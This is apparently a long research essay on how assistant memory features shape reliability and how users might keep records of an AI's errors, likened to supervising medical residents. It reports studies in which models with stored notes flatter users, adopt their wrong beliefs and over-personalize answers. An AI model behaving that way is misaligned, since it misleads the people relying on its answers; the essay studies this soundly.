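OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two forms of storage. Saved memories are separate items, such as a trip the user asked ChatGPT to remember. The newer form is a broad summary. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), a background process builds this summary from many conversations and updates it over time, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, and it looks for personal context only when that is likely to improve the answer.

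Claude saves short notes by topic during a conversation, and users can read and edit them. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the notes cover the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, how they like to communicate, and their coding style. Gemini can search a user's email and photos, which often contain far more text than the model can read at once. Google therefore selects and condenses the relevant pieces, which it calls "context packing" (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*).

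None of these descriptions mentions the assistant's own errors. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, its scores rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for factual recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for preferences and from 52.2% to 75.1% for accuracy over time. An assistant could score 100% on all three without any record that it gave this user a wrong dose in March. Past conversations contain the mistakes that users pointed out, and a search may find one, but the documentation doesn't describe any feature that collects or counts them.

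### Facts, instructions and mistakes

A memory can hold three kinds of content, and imagining the same user with a different assistant helps to tell them apart.

| Content | Example | Still true with a different assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and tastes | The user has a gluten allergy and likes brief answers | Yes |
| Instructions | Run the tests before saving changes to the code | Usually |
| The assistant's corrected mistakes | Twice gave the adult dose for a child | No |

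Only a record of the assistant's own mistakes resembles what the attending knows about her resident, and most of what assistants store is about the user instead. Anthropic has an experimental feature for moving memories between Claude and other companies' assistants, which makes sense only for notes that are true no matter which assistant reads them.

The closest thing to a supervisor's notes in these products is a file that programmers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises adding to this file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something Claude should have known. Programmers therefore put what they know about Claude's faults into the file, but they write it as rules for Claude to follow. "Run the tests before saving changes" may be there because Claude skipped the tests twice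 or because the team has always worked that way. The rule alone doesn't show which reason applies, or how often Claude has broken it since.

Claude also treats the file as guidance and may not follow it. To block an action outright, a programmer has to set up a separate program. Similarly, an attending who has told her resident to name a second diagnosis still has to check whether he does.

### Agents that store their failures

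Claude Code also writes notes for itself, based partly on the user's corrections. Researchers have extended this to agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debugging assistant without memory that, on Monday, retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at IBM. After an agent attempts a task, the system extracts one to three short lessons from the agent's own actions, such as one about reading only part of a long list of results. It merges similar lessons into guidelines, which the agent reads before later tasks. Giving the model DeepSeek-V3.2 all 191 guidelines raised its task completion rate on the AppWorld benchmark by 9.5 percentage points. The best number of guidelines differed between models.

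Each guideline also records how many lessons went into it, which is the closest these notes come to a tally. But an attending deciding whether to come to the bedside needs the error rate, which this count doesn't provide. If a guideline combined lessons from 12 failures, the agent might have attempted that kind of task 15 times, for an error rate of 80%, or 400 times, for an error rate of 3%.

In this system the learner keeps the record. A resident who logged his own mistakes would leave out the ones he never noticed, and an agent has the same problem unless something outside it reports the result. *Memory as Belief* (2026) supplies that report by showing the model that writes the lessons several attempts at one problem, each with an authoritative label of success or failure. If every attempt failed, the model may record only a pitfall or a check to perform, not a positive answer. *Don't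 Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) ties each lesson to particular decisions in the attempt, so that a reader can trace it back to its evidence.

The form of the record also matters. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compares giving an agent plain records of past tasks and their outcomes with giving it rules that a model has derived from such records. A supervisor could count successes and failures in the plain records, but not in a list of rules for avoiding trouble.

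### What happens to a correction

In ordinary chats, the mistake may be the user's. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested what memory systems do with it. They took questions with known answers and simulated a conversation in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about each one. A commercial memory system made notes on the conversation, and a model then answered the question with those notes in front of it. The researchers looked at questions the model had answered correctly with no notes, and counted how often it now switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

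| What the model read first | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The source of the moral questions had excluded controversial cases, so the questions were not open dilemmas. Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the damage to extraction, which keeps snippets of what the user said and loses the context that corrected it. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user then admitted the error. An assistant that corrects a stubborn user may therefore store the error without the correction.

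Agents that write their own notes have a similar weakness. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 two-part tasks on each of 16 models in two agent systems. In one task, a user insisted that throwing things away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent told the client to catalog every item using the same method.

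Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs in which it had not. Part of this gap may arise because agents tend to save claims they would have relied on anyway. But when Mao and colleagues firmly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to that of runs without a saved note, so the notes probably cause many of the failures. Newer models relied on the claim less often: GPT-6-Sol's failure rates were 15% and 13% in the two systems, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5. Even among newer models, though, the failure rate more than doubled when the agent had saved a note.

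In 38.8% of runs, the claim appeared in the note with more authority than the user had given it. The same error can occur in a clinical handover if one supervisor's passing worry reaches the next as an established fact about the trainee. Editing the note helped more than correcting the agent in conversation, but it reduced failures by only about six percentage points.

### More agreement with a profile

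The users in these experiments were simulated. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations from 38 US college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 messages on average. A model then used each student's conversations to write a memory profile, a stored summary of the user that an assistant reads before answering.

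The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with the student's memory profile. An AI judge counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

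| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it agreed, and for some models even unrelated synthetic conversations increased agreement. Jain and colleagues could not test commercial memory features, because developers don't give outside programs access to them,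 so the figures apply to a simple profile they built themselves.

A second test did depend on knowing the user. Two models explained political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the models the conversation history made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But students rated explanations about a quarter to half a point closer, on a four-point scale, when the model had inferred their politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing.

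In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Each of their 3,298 test messages contained a claim annotated for validity and was written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user. They gave these messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user.

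Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points from roughly 22%, an increase of about a third. All 14 models got worse, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile changed the rate little. This differs from what Jain and colleagues found about advice, perhaps because Bhattacharjee and colleagues had written each claim to suit the person in the profile.

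The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, but it was about the same for claims with serious consequences (a rise of 6.99 points) as for the rest (6.94). If memory works similarly in medical advice, a patient with chest pain can't count on the assistant to ignore her profile just because the question is important.

### Notes that crowd out the question

Memory can also distort an answer without making the assistant flatter the user. In a hypothetical example from Venkatachary, Gemini plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, a fault that Google calls "tunnel vision". *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 test questions to measure three forms of over-personalization: bringing up irrelevant facts about the user, repeating the same ones, and sacrificing accuracy to agree with the user.

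In tests of six models with four memory methods, scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it. Some of this drop comes from the comparison itself, since an assistant without memory can't bring up irrelevant memories. The questions that contained a factual error related to the user's profile are more informative. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 at resisting such errors without memory, and between 38 and 44 with it.

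Better recall did not prevent the problem. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS correctly answered 78% of questions about users' histories on a separate test, compared with 49% for simple text retrieval, but it scored lower on OP-Bench, with 42 against 56. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems returned notes even for unrelated questions, and that models weighted each word of those notes more than twice as heavily as each word of the question. Filtering or compressing the notes helped only partly and often made personalization worse.

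When Zhang, Liu and August asked human annotators and models which facts about a user should influence an answer, the models picked 20% to 40% more facts than the annotators did.

### Less reliable and better liked

None of these studies measured whether users were happier with the less accurate answers. The nearest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who also examined three sets of human preference labels to see whether the answer people preferred was more or less validating than the one they rejected. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5% of cases and less validating in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

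These margins are small, and they were often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with true factual claims, so the labels don't show that people generally reward flattery. One exception was in Chatbot Arena, where the margin was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts. In Community Alignment, the margin for such claims was −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users choosing the answer they like, and personal conflicts are the subject on which memory profiles had large effects in the study by Jain and colleagues. On that subject at least, memory could well make an assistant less reliable and better liked, much as OpenAI's GPT-4o update pleased the people who tried it.

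### When knowing the user makes the answer better

There is still a strong case for memory, because good advice often depends on the circumstances of the person asking. A patient who has mentioned that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, should get different advice about painkillers, because ibuprofen would raise her risk of bleeding. A doctor who ignored her medication to stay impartial would give her worse advice.

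OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives general rules and leaves the diver to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names a trigger that works with the diver's camera housing and one of their two flashes, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both. The developer chose this example, and it is only one case. The recall scores show that ChatGPT uses stored facts more often, but they don't measure how much its advice improves. Still, the right answer to a question like this depends on the user, and an assistant can't give it without the relevant facts about them.

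Bensal and colleagues found that when the simulated user had been right, memory corrected 72% to 87% of the model's wrong answers on moral questions and 38% to 43% on science questions. But on science questions, reading the whole conversation worked about as well, correcting 40%. These gains come from the same deference to the user that makes answers worse when the user is wrong.

Whether memory improves accuracy overall depends on how often the user is right. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 moral questions correctly without memory. If the stored belief is always right, and memory corrects 80% of the model's errors, the model gains four correct answers. If the stored belief is always wrong, the model would lose 39 at Mem0's rate of 41%. Memory would then improve accuracy only for users who are right more than about 90% of the time. On the science questions, the threshold is about 40%, because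 GPT-5.2 makes more errors without memory and seldom adopts the user's wrong belief.

A memory system would do best to store circumstances and leave out opinions, but the two can look identical in a note. "Has acid reflux" may be a doctor's diagnosis or the user's own explanation for tightness in her chest. The assistant should use the diagnosis in its answer but question the user's explanation. By default, Claude doesn't store health information, which protects users' privacy but also excludes the facts that matter most to medical advice. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as the example of something users may want to let Claude store.

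### One assistant, different reliability

Memory gives an assistant a real relationship term, whether it helps or harms, because the same model behaves differently with different people. An attending's particular view of a resident may exist only in her mind, whereas memory changes the assistant's actual behavior. A developer's tests of the model without memory may not apply to someone who uses it with memory, and that person's own earlier experience may be out of date if the notes have grown since.

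A user can test whether memory changes ChatGPT's answers by asking the same question several times with memory and several times in temporary chats, which ignore stored memories. If the two sets of answers consistently differ, the stored memories are probably the reason. She still has to check the answers against another source to learn which is right.

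## Building a record of an AI system's own reliability

Programmers who work with an AI agent every day see it succeed and fail hundreds of times, much as an attending physician sees a resident. If they learn from this when the agent needs watching, the way they supervise it should change.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such a change among users of Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user had turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn runs from the user's message until Claude stops working.)

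Anthropic interprets the two increases as a single change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Hospitals do something similar when they move a resident from direct to indirect supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

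The same figures could arise without anyone learning anything about Claude. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If all 20 keep using Claude Code but only 30 of the 80 do, automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, though nobody has changed their behavior. Anthropic mentions two other possibilities. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some may have adjusted the default settings to suit themselves. Habit could also play a part. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

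If users learn when to trust Claude, they should check it less where it is reliable and more where it isn't. The closest evidence comes from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of those agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, which would reduce checking regardless of reliability. Researchers would have to compare users' interruptions with verified outcomes to find out whether experience makes users better supervisors.

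### What users learn about an assistant's errors

Laboratory experiments allow that comparison, because the researchers know which answers are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five with an AI assistant. The researchers had the assistant always argue for the right answer with some people and always for a wrong answer with others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%.

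In an earlier test, people had answered only 47% of these questions correctly, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. A physician asking about her own specialty would be better able to check it. But the result fits what the San Francisco preceptors described, since they too heard many presentations and saw few outcomes. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance started high and fell only once people had evidence of errors. A user who gets no such evidence may keep trusting the system as much as they did at first.

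People often don't change their estimates of an AI system's reliability, even after feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people worked with AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 tasks, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the estimate stayed the same, although some people may have changed their minds slightly and rounded to the same number.

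*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by having people bid money rather than state their beliefs. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. People who had seen one error bid $0.27 on average, and people who had seen five bid $0.21. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth $0.45 to them after one error and $0.25 after five. Bids therefore fell as errors increased, but by less than a third as much as the tool's record would justify. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

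Besides her resident's overall error rate, an attending knows that the resident is fine with pneumonia and weak on chest pain. People seem to find that kind of pattern hard to learn about AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people estimated how well another person or an AI system had done on 16 sets of trivia questions covering four topics. Most participants saw the real score after each set. By the end, their estimates for individual topics still didn't match the real scores, and they assumed more strongly of an AI system than of a person that skill in one topic meant skill in the others. The AI systems in that study are now very old. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) found something similar in a game where people label blood vessels in videos as flowing or stalled. After working with an AI assistant, 72% of players did not know,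 or were unsure, what kinds of error it made. Most thought it erred equally on both kinds of vessel, whichever version of the assistant they had used.

Telling people about the errors works better. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of how the AI performed on particular groups of cases, with 225 participants across three kinds of task. The descriptions helped participants correct the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. A written record could therefore be more useful than months of experience, and a new user could have it on the first day.

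### Estimating ability, difficulty and severity

A raw success rate is a poor record if learners have faced different work. Item response theory, which test designers developed to compare people who sat different examinations, separates the learner's ability from the difficulty of each question. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives its simplest form, the Rasch model:

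P(learner is correct) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

Suppose assistant A answers 88% of a set of routine cases correctly, and assistant B answers 73% of a set of hard ones. If the routine cases have a difficulty of −1 and the hard ones 1, A's ability is 1 and B's is 2. B is the better assistant despite its lower score, and would answer about 95% of the routine cases correctly.

The formula looks like Bradley–Terry, but it compares a learner's ability with a task's difficulty instead of comparing two answers. Ability therefore stays in the formula, whereas it cancels out when a rater compares two answers from the same learner. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change the predictions, so analysts fix the scale, for instance by setting the average difficulty to zero. The predicted chance of a correct answer is an absolute quantity whichever scale they choose.

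A single ability score can't represent a resident who is weak only on chest pain. Kelly and colleagues predicted people's estimates better when they gave each learner a separate ability for each topic, but that version needs more data. Question difficulty is especially hard to estimate for AI because, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a human examination may have thousands of candidates, while an AI benchmark may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models. For estimating difficulty, a thousand copies of one model count as one candidate.

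When people score the work, their severity has to come out as well. The many-facet Rasch model adds it:

log-odds of score k over score k − 1 = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

The threshold reflects how readily a rater uses each point on the scale. If an answer has a quality of 2, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold is zero, a rater with a severity of 0 who is choosing between two adjacent scores gives the higher one 82% of the time. A strict rater with a severity of 1 does so 62% of the time.

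Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied this model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them AI models, and adjusting for the raters changed how the sources ranked. The model works only if raters score some of the same summaries. If only one person rates a set, low scores could mean either a strict rater or poor summaries. They also tried to add a term for the source, which would have been the learner term, but could not estimate it from these data, so they fitted the model to each source separately. Some raters then looked stricter with some sources than with others, though many of those estimates rest on few ratings.

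Such differences belong in the relationship term, which these models usually leave out. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the usual versions treat a rater as equally severe with everyone, and that this may be unrealistic. Verified outcomes, such as a scan that shows a clot, avoid the problem because they hold every resident to the same standard. The severity term then drops out, and the Rasch model is enough.

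All of these models treat ability as fixed, but a resident improves. Knowledge tracing, which tutoring software has used since the 1990s, keeps a running probability, P, that a learner has mastered a skill. It assumes that someone who has mastered the skill still slips with probability s, and that someone who hasn't will guess right with probability g. After a correct answer,

updated P = P(1 − s) / (P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g)

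The method then adds (1 − updated P) × t, where t is the chance that the exercise taught the skill. With P = 0.5, s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1, one correct answer raises P to 0.84, and one mistake lowers it to 0.20. Because learning can happen at any step, recent answers count for more than old ones, as they do when an attending judges whether a resident is improving.

An AI model doesn't usually learn this way. Its weights stay the same from one case to the next, so apart from any stored notes, t is zero until the developer retrains or replaces the model, when everything may change at once. In a record of an AI model, it is therefore more important to include the version number with every case than to include a learning curve.

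### Rankings for one prompt or one user

Some public leaderboards already break performance down by task. Chatbot Arena's ordinary leaderboard gives each model one score based on everyone's votes. Only 0.6% of its prompts are about SQL, a database language, so a stable SQL ranking would need around a million votes across all prompts. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to score each of 130 models on a given prompt. The gap between two models' scores predicts which answer a voter would prefer, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

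Combining these predictions over a user's past prompts gives a ranking of models for that user. The ranking is personalized only to what the user tends to ask, whereas the rater weights in a personalized reward model reflect the user's taste. A hospital could use the ranking to find the model that voters would prefer on questions like its own.

Frick and colleagues also use votes that both answers are bad, an option that ordinary preference labels lack. One version of their method compares every model with an imaginary bad one whose score is fixed at zero. A high score then means that people seldom reject the model's answers outright. This restores some of the absolute level that comparisons cancel, but only as a measure of approval. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 135,634 Arena votes and found that model rankings changed with the type of prompt. It also found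 that people were voting on matters a vote can't settle well. The question of how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" appeared 205 times, and on more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, voters picked a winner 79% of the time.

However, the method does not require votes. If the training data recorded whether each answer was correct, the same design would predict errors from the prompt.

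### Nineteen correct answers out of twenty

Suppose a hospital has checked 20 of an assistant's answers about chest pain against verified outcomes, and 19 were right. The success rate is 95%, but with so few cases luck could account for a good deal of it. Biswas and colleagues used a standard formula as their benchmark for how people ought to update:

estimated accuracy = (S × p₀ + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

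Here p₀ is the accuracy expected beforehand, and S is the number of cases that expectation counts as. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% seems equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), then p₀ = 0.5 and S = 2. Under this prior, the estimate is (1 + 19) / (2 + 20), or 0.91, and there is a 5% chance that the true accuracy is below 0.79.

The attending's threshold for going to the bedside was a 5% chance of error. If she applies the same threshold here, she should still check every answer, because the estimated error rate is 9%. If the next 19 answers are all correct, the estimate falls to 2/41, just under 5%, and she could reasonably stop checking every one.

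For more dangerous tasks, she would want a stronger guarantee. If the error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05 when p = 0.01, which takes 299 consecutive correct answers. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the number needed at this confidence level.

| Error rate to rule out | Checked cases needed, with no failures | One user checking 5 a week | 1,000 users each checking 5 a week |
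|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| 5% | 59 | 12 weeks | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 14 months | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11 years | 4 days |

A single failure raises the number of cases needed to show a failure rate below 1% from about 300 to about 470. Judging by these numbers, most people's experience with an assistant would be too limited to justify leaving it unsupervised with anything dangerous, even if they had checked every answer.

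### What copies make possible

The last column of the table has no equivalent in a hospital. Supervisors can infer little about one resident from another's mistakes, and only a few supervisors see the same resident at work. But thousands of people may use the same version of an AI model. If two of them give it the same prompt, instructions and settings, the answers come from the same probability distribution, so an error that one user verifies is evidence about how reliable the other's answer is.

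A new user of an assistant can start from everyone else's checked cases instead of the uniform prior, then use her own record to adjust the estimate. If the pooled record shows 98% accuracy on questions like hers, and she treats it as worth 100 cases, then adding her own 19 successes in 20 gives an estimate of (98 + 19) / 120, or 0.975, compared with 0.91 under the uniform prior.

The more the assistant's true error rate varies from user to user, the more weight her own cases deserve. Raj's formula for the weight on an individual's own data, τ² / (τ² + V), applies here too, where τ is the standard deviation of true error rates across users and V is the uncertainty in this user's rate. Say the pooled error rate is 2% and she has seen one error in 20 cases, a rate of 5%. If τ is one percentage point, her own record gets 9% of the weight and her estimated error rate is 2.3%. If τ is five points,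 her record gets 72% and the estimate is 4.2%.

A personal record is therefore worth keeping to learn how reliable the assistant is with the user's kind of cases, the documents and instructions she gives it, her way of asking, and the notes it has stored about her. Memory can change the same model's answers substantially, so τ may be large for people who use it. If none of these differs from the rest of the pool, she has learned only what others could already have told her, even after months with the assistant.

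Pooling requires distinct cases, since 205 questions about "strawberry" provide little more evidence than one. It also requires users to report successes as well as failures. If they report every error but only a tenth of correct answers, a 2% error rate will look like 17%. And since every copy of the model has the same faults, a mistake that the pooled records don't yet show may be happening in every hospital that uses it.

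### When the model changes

Developers replace their models often, and a record of the old version's reliability may not apply to the new one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to the hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions with the more accurate system because she still trusts it on those patients.

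One experiment used an online game in which an AI partner judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept its verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves and earn nothing. Always accepting the verdicts of an 80% accurate partner earns nothing on average, so players could profit only by learning which objects it got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, some players' partners improved to 85% accuracy but began to make new kinds of error. Those players did worse than they would have with the original partner, because they had to learn its mistakes again. Players did better when the partner's accuracy rose by the same amount without new errors.

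Updates can break things that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On 500 short programming problems, every update also broke between 17 and 40 solutions the older version had got right. No single warning sign, such as low confidence from the new model, identified the broken answers across all tasks and updates. The number of correct answers lost also depends on how the prompt is worded. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the judgments that had been correct. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 lost 4.8% with that prompt and 11.5%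 with another.

Updates weaken the case for relying on personal experience much more than the case for pooling. After an update, the pool can replace 300 checked cases in a day, while a single user needs another 14 months, by which time the developer will probably have released something else. Unlike with a resident, the hospital can also rerun all 300 old cases through the new version and list the ones that now fail, provided it has kept its prompts and the verified outcomes. This is simple when the answer is a diagnosis or a number. With open-ended advice, someone has to judge each new answer, and an agent that books appointments or changes records can't repeat its old work without a realistic copy of the system it acted on. The test is also valid only if the developer hasn't trained the new version on those cases.

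### Unusual caseloads

A pooled average can badly mislead a user whose work is unlike other people's. Suppose 95% of the cases in the pool are routine, and an assistant gets 1% of them wrong. The other 5% involve rare conditions, and it gets 21% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 2%, but at a specialist clinic where half the patients have rare conditions, it will be wrong 11% of the time.

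If the pool records the type of each case, the clinic can make this correction using only the two error rates and its own mix of patients, without checking any of its own answers. The correction fails when the pool has few or no cases of the type the clinic treats. Somebody then has to predict the error rate from other types of cases.

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tested how well that works. Their method extends the Rasch model by computing a question's demands from its text:

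P(model is correct) = sigmoid(baseline + abilities · demands)

The baseline is the model's general success rate on that type of task. Abilities and demands are lists of numbers, which the formula combines the same way the reward-feature model combines features and weights. The researchers fitted the method on one type of task and used it to rank new questions by how likely a given model was to answer them correctly. The rankings were good for questions of the same type but much closer to chance for other types, even by the reported figure, which only the best-predicted tenth of models reached. Predictions of which of several models would do best on a question carried over somewhat better to other types of task. Shang and colleagues conclude that such predictions can't replace direct testing on representative data.

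A clinic with unusual patients therefore needs its own checked cases. These are also the most useful cases to add to the pool, because similar clinics can't find them elsewhere. For the same reason, an attending's long experience with one resident is most valuable on cases that other supervisors haven't seen him handle.

### Entrustment for AI

In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) propose using entrustment, a concept from medical education, to guide how health professions education adopts AI. They argue that entrustment can help educators identify and reduce the risks of generative tools with limited transparency, and that without such safeguards, commercial motives will shape the field instead of the field's own principles.

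Under this proposal, a hospital would decide task by task what an assistant may do, which is more practical than a general verdict that a model is "safe" or "accurate". The hospital might let the assistant draft discharge letters that a physician reads before signing, answer routine questions about appointments with a weekly review, and, for chest pain, only suggest diagnoses. It could use the checked record to decide each step toward less supervision. For instance, it might require 59 cases without a failure before physicians stop reading every letter closely, and 299 before the assistant answers any medical question alone. After an update, the assistant would return to the first step on every task until it had passed the old cases again.

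Entrustment also depends on whether the learner asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. But it may not have stopped at the right moments, so a record should show both whether the assistant asked and whether it would have been right without asking. Suppose an assistant's own answer would be wrong in ten of 100 cases. If it asks for help in eight of those ten and in 12 of the other 90, it interrupts the supervisor 20 times, and only two errors reach the patient without warning. If another assistant makes the same ten errors but never asks, all ten reach the patient, though both assistants would score the same on a test of accuracy alone.

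An AI model differs from a resident in who holds the evidence about its reliability. A residency program employs the people who watch the trainee, and its committee can call them in. An AI model's checked cases are scattered among its users, and the developer, which sees the most conversations, rarely learns how a patient fared. Someone would have to collect the outcomes before any committee could use them.

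### A crossed experiment

Researchers could measure whether people learn anything from a relationship with one assistant that they can't learn from pooled records. In a crossed design, twenty physicians might each work with the same four assistants. With 100 cases for each pair, the study would cover 8,000 cases and, at an error rate of 5%, about 400 failures. The researchers would assign cases to assistants at random, keep each model's version fixed, and include some cases that every pair handles, to provide the overlap that the Rasch models need. Reviewers who didn't know which physician or assistant had handled a case would determine whether the answer was right.

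The first half of the cases would build up the histories. The researchers would then try to predict failures in the second half, adding one kind of information at a time:

1. The text of the prompt
2. Which physician wrote it
3. The assistant's checked history with all the other physicians
4. The checked history of this physician with this assistant

If the prompt alone predicts failures as well as all four together, failures depend on the task, and a hospital could use the question to decide which answers to check. That would be surprising if the four assistants differed in quality, but quite possible if they were similar.

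If adding the physician's identity improved the predictions, it would mean that some physicians have harder patients, or ask in ways that lead to more errors, and that the text of the prompt doesn't fully reveal this. The improvement could not come from taste, because the failures are verified. The researchers could also replace the physician's name with the personal vector from a reward model fitted to that physician's preferences. Testing whether the vector improves the predictions would show whether personalized reward models contain some evidence about reliability or reproduce only preferences.

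The third step tests the pooling argument. If an assistant's record with 19 other physicians predicts its failures with the twentieth, that physician can use the record on her first day. If the record adds little beyond the prompt, either the assistants are equally good or their errors are too scattered for a record of this size to reveal a pattern. The researchers should also try this step before the second one, because a physician's identity and an assistant's history may share some information, and any predictive value they share will be attributed to whichever is added first.

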